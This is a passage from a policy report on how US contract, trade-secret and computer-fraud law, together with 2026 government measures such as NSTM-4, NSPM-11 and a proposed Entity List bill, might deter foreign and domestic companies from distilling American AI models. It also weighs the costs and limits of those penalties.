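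A contract can forbid uses that copyright allows, which is why providers rely on their terms of service. But a contract binds only those who accepted it, and a developer that buys conversation records from a data vendor may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

For breach of contract, American courts usually award enough money to put the injured company where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. They rarely add more as punishment, and the company has to prove its loss. In the worked example, a copy that arrives after 4 months costs the leader $1,120m in profit. If courts awarded the full amount, a one-in-six chance of having to pay would deter the copier. But if the copier shows that it could have released a comparable model after 7 months without the leader's outputs, the provable loss falls to $420m, and the chance of paying would have to be about 43 per cent.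 A provider that sues therefore has to prove how much capability the copier gained by copying, which outsiders have been unable to measure.

A court could also order the copier to stop collecting answers, though this would come too late for a model it had already trained. A judgment also has little effect if the copier has nothing within the court's reach. Alibaba is a more promising target than a private Chinese start-up because it does business in the United States and is listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

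Trade-secret law, which xAI tried to use against OpenAI, is poorly suited to protecting a model's ordinary answers, because the provider sells them to millions of people. It is better suited to protecting hidden reasoning, which providers encrypt or summarise. The federal statute counts misrepresentation as an improper means of getting a secret, which might cover opening accounts under false names, but it expressly permits reverse engineering. Just Security calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

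*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) offers providers some support. A competitor had used a program to collect millions of life-insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court ruled that taking enough of them could amount to misappropriating the secret database behind the site, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The comparison with copying a model is imperfect because the quotes came straight from the database, whereas a model's answers do not reproduce its weights.

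Prosecutors could also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. According to Just Security, the Act may apply more directly than trade-secret law where a copier used fraudulent credentials. But the United States would struggle to enforce an indictment under either law against people in China.

### Government action since April 2026

A House member introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, according to The Next Web, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which entities had extracted capabilities from American models, and require a public list of them. A review committee that includes Commerce Department officials would then vote on adding those entities to the Entity List. The bill would also let the president freeze their property.

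The White House issued memorandum NSTM-4 the next day. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four commitments: tell American AI companies about the actors and tactics involved, help the companies coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major US response to the companies' complaints. The first three commitments could make copying harder. The fourth did not change the expected penalty, and IAPS soon asked for specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and advanced chips.

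On 24 April the State Department reportedly cabled its diplomats to warn foreign governments about extraction by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security.

In June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that tells the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, including distillation (The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*). Reuters reported that the government also came close that month to penalizing more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, by putting them on the Entity List. The government held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*).

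The security agencies' advisory followed in September, but no company has to act on its recommendations. In October a bipartisan group in Congress proposed that the standards agency NIST write federal guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor argued that such attacks reward stealing over innovation.

By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, and Zhou found no comprehensive federal policy on it. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the April bill and the government to use the list. On 20 November a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction. NSTM-4 and NSPM-11 are in force, but they instruct government agencies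 and do not penalise copiers. The October sanctions on the company founded by Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, punished the theft of files rather than distillation.

### Whether penalties would deter copiers

Just Security argues that only the government can impose penalties heavy enough to deter copying, and proposes doing so in stages. The government would start by putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If that failed, the president would declare a national emergency over the taking of AI capabilities, bar American cloud companies from renting computing power to the developers for training, and sanction the individuals and resellers involved. In the last stage, the government would freeze the developers' property and bar Americans from doing business with them. At each stage, it would tell the developers what they had to do to have the penalties lifted.

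Those conditions matter because a penalty deters copying only if a company can avoid it by not copying. Suppose a listing would cost a Chinese developer $600m, and the developer expects a 50 per cent chance of being listed if it copies. If it also expects a 40 per cent chance when it doesn't copy, because of the wider rivalry between the two countries, copying adds only $60m to its expected loss. A plan to list more than 100 companies at once could easily make developers think they might well be listed even if they don't copy.

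Z.ai's record also raises doubts about whether trade restrictions deter copying. The Commerce Department put the company, then usually known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic and the security agencies accuse it of having distilled American models since then. The listing may have made chips harder for the company to get, which would have made a rival's outputs more attractive, and the company no longer had a clean record to protect.

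Uren doubts that the United States can close the market through which people in China buy access to American models. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists use it, some paying 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Conversation records useful for distillation are a by-product of this trade. The resellers would therefore stay in business even if every AI developer stopped buying from them. Uren thinks action against particular companies is more likely to work, but doubts that the Trump administration will risk its relations with Beijing to take it.

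The government has already tried a far stricter measure for other reasons, putting export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and lifting them at the end of June. Uren thinks the controls probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using the models. Using such controls to prevent copying would therefore deprive the leading developer of the income they were meant to protect.

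Both sides accept that penalties have drawbacks. Just Security expects China to retaliate, most seriously by restricting exports of critical minerals, and acknowledges that cloud companies would have to screen customers more closely. Freezing a developer's property would also raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on its open-weight models, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

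Nathan Lambert bases his warning about broad rules on such cases. A law against training on another company's model outputs would cover Thinking Machines' Inkling, academic research and much of the ordinary work on open models, while a law against obtaining access by fraud would not. The fraud law would also be easier to enforce, because a provider can show from its own records that a customer lied about its identity, while proof of what the customer trained would be in the customer's files. But it would miss a copier that opened its account honestly and then broke the terms.

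### Copying between American companies

Almost none of the government's measures would apply to an American developer that copies a rival's model. NSTM-4 and the April bill are about foreign actors, the sanctions proposed in Just Security are for foreign threats, and Anthropic's regional restrictions don't cover a company in California. Elon Musk's admission that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models would not put xAI on the bill's list.

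Providers can still act on their own. Anthropic has previously blocked OpenAI and xAI from its API, and its protection of hidden reasoning on Fable 5.2 applies to American accounts as well as foreign ones. Sharing intelligence with other developers is more awkward, because a provider might be describing its detection methods to the company it should be watching.

Contract law should work better against an American copier than against a foreign one, because an American copier has assets that a court can seize and has to hand over its training records if the case reaches discovery. The provider could then find out how many of its model's answers the rival used and compare the rival model's test scores before and after that stage of training. Before suing, the provider would have to weigh these benefits against losing a large customer and opening its own training records to the rival's lawyers.
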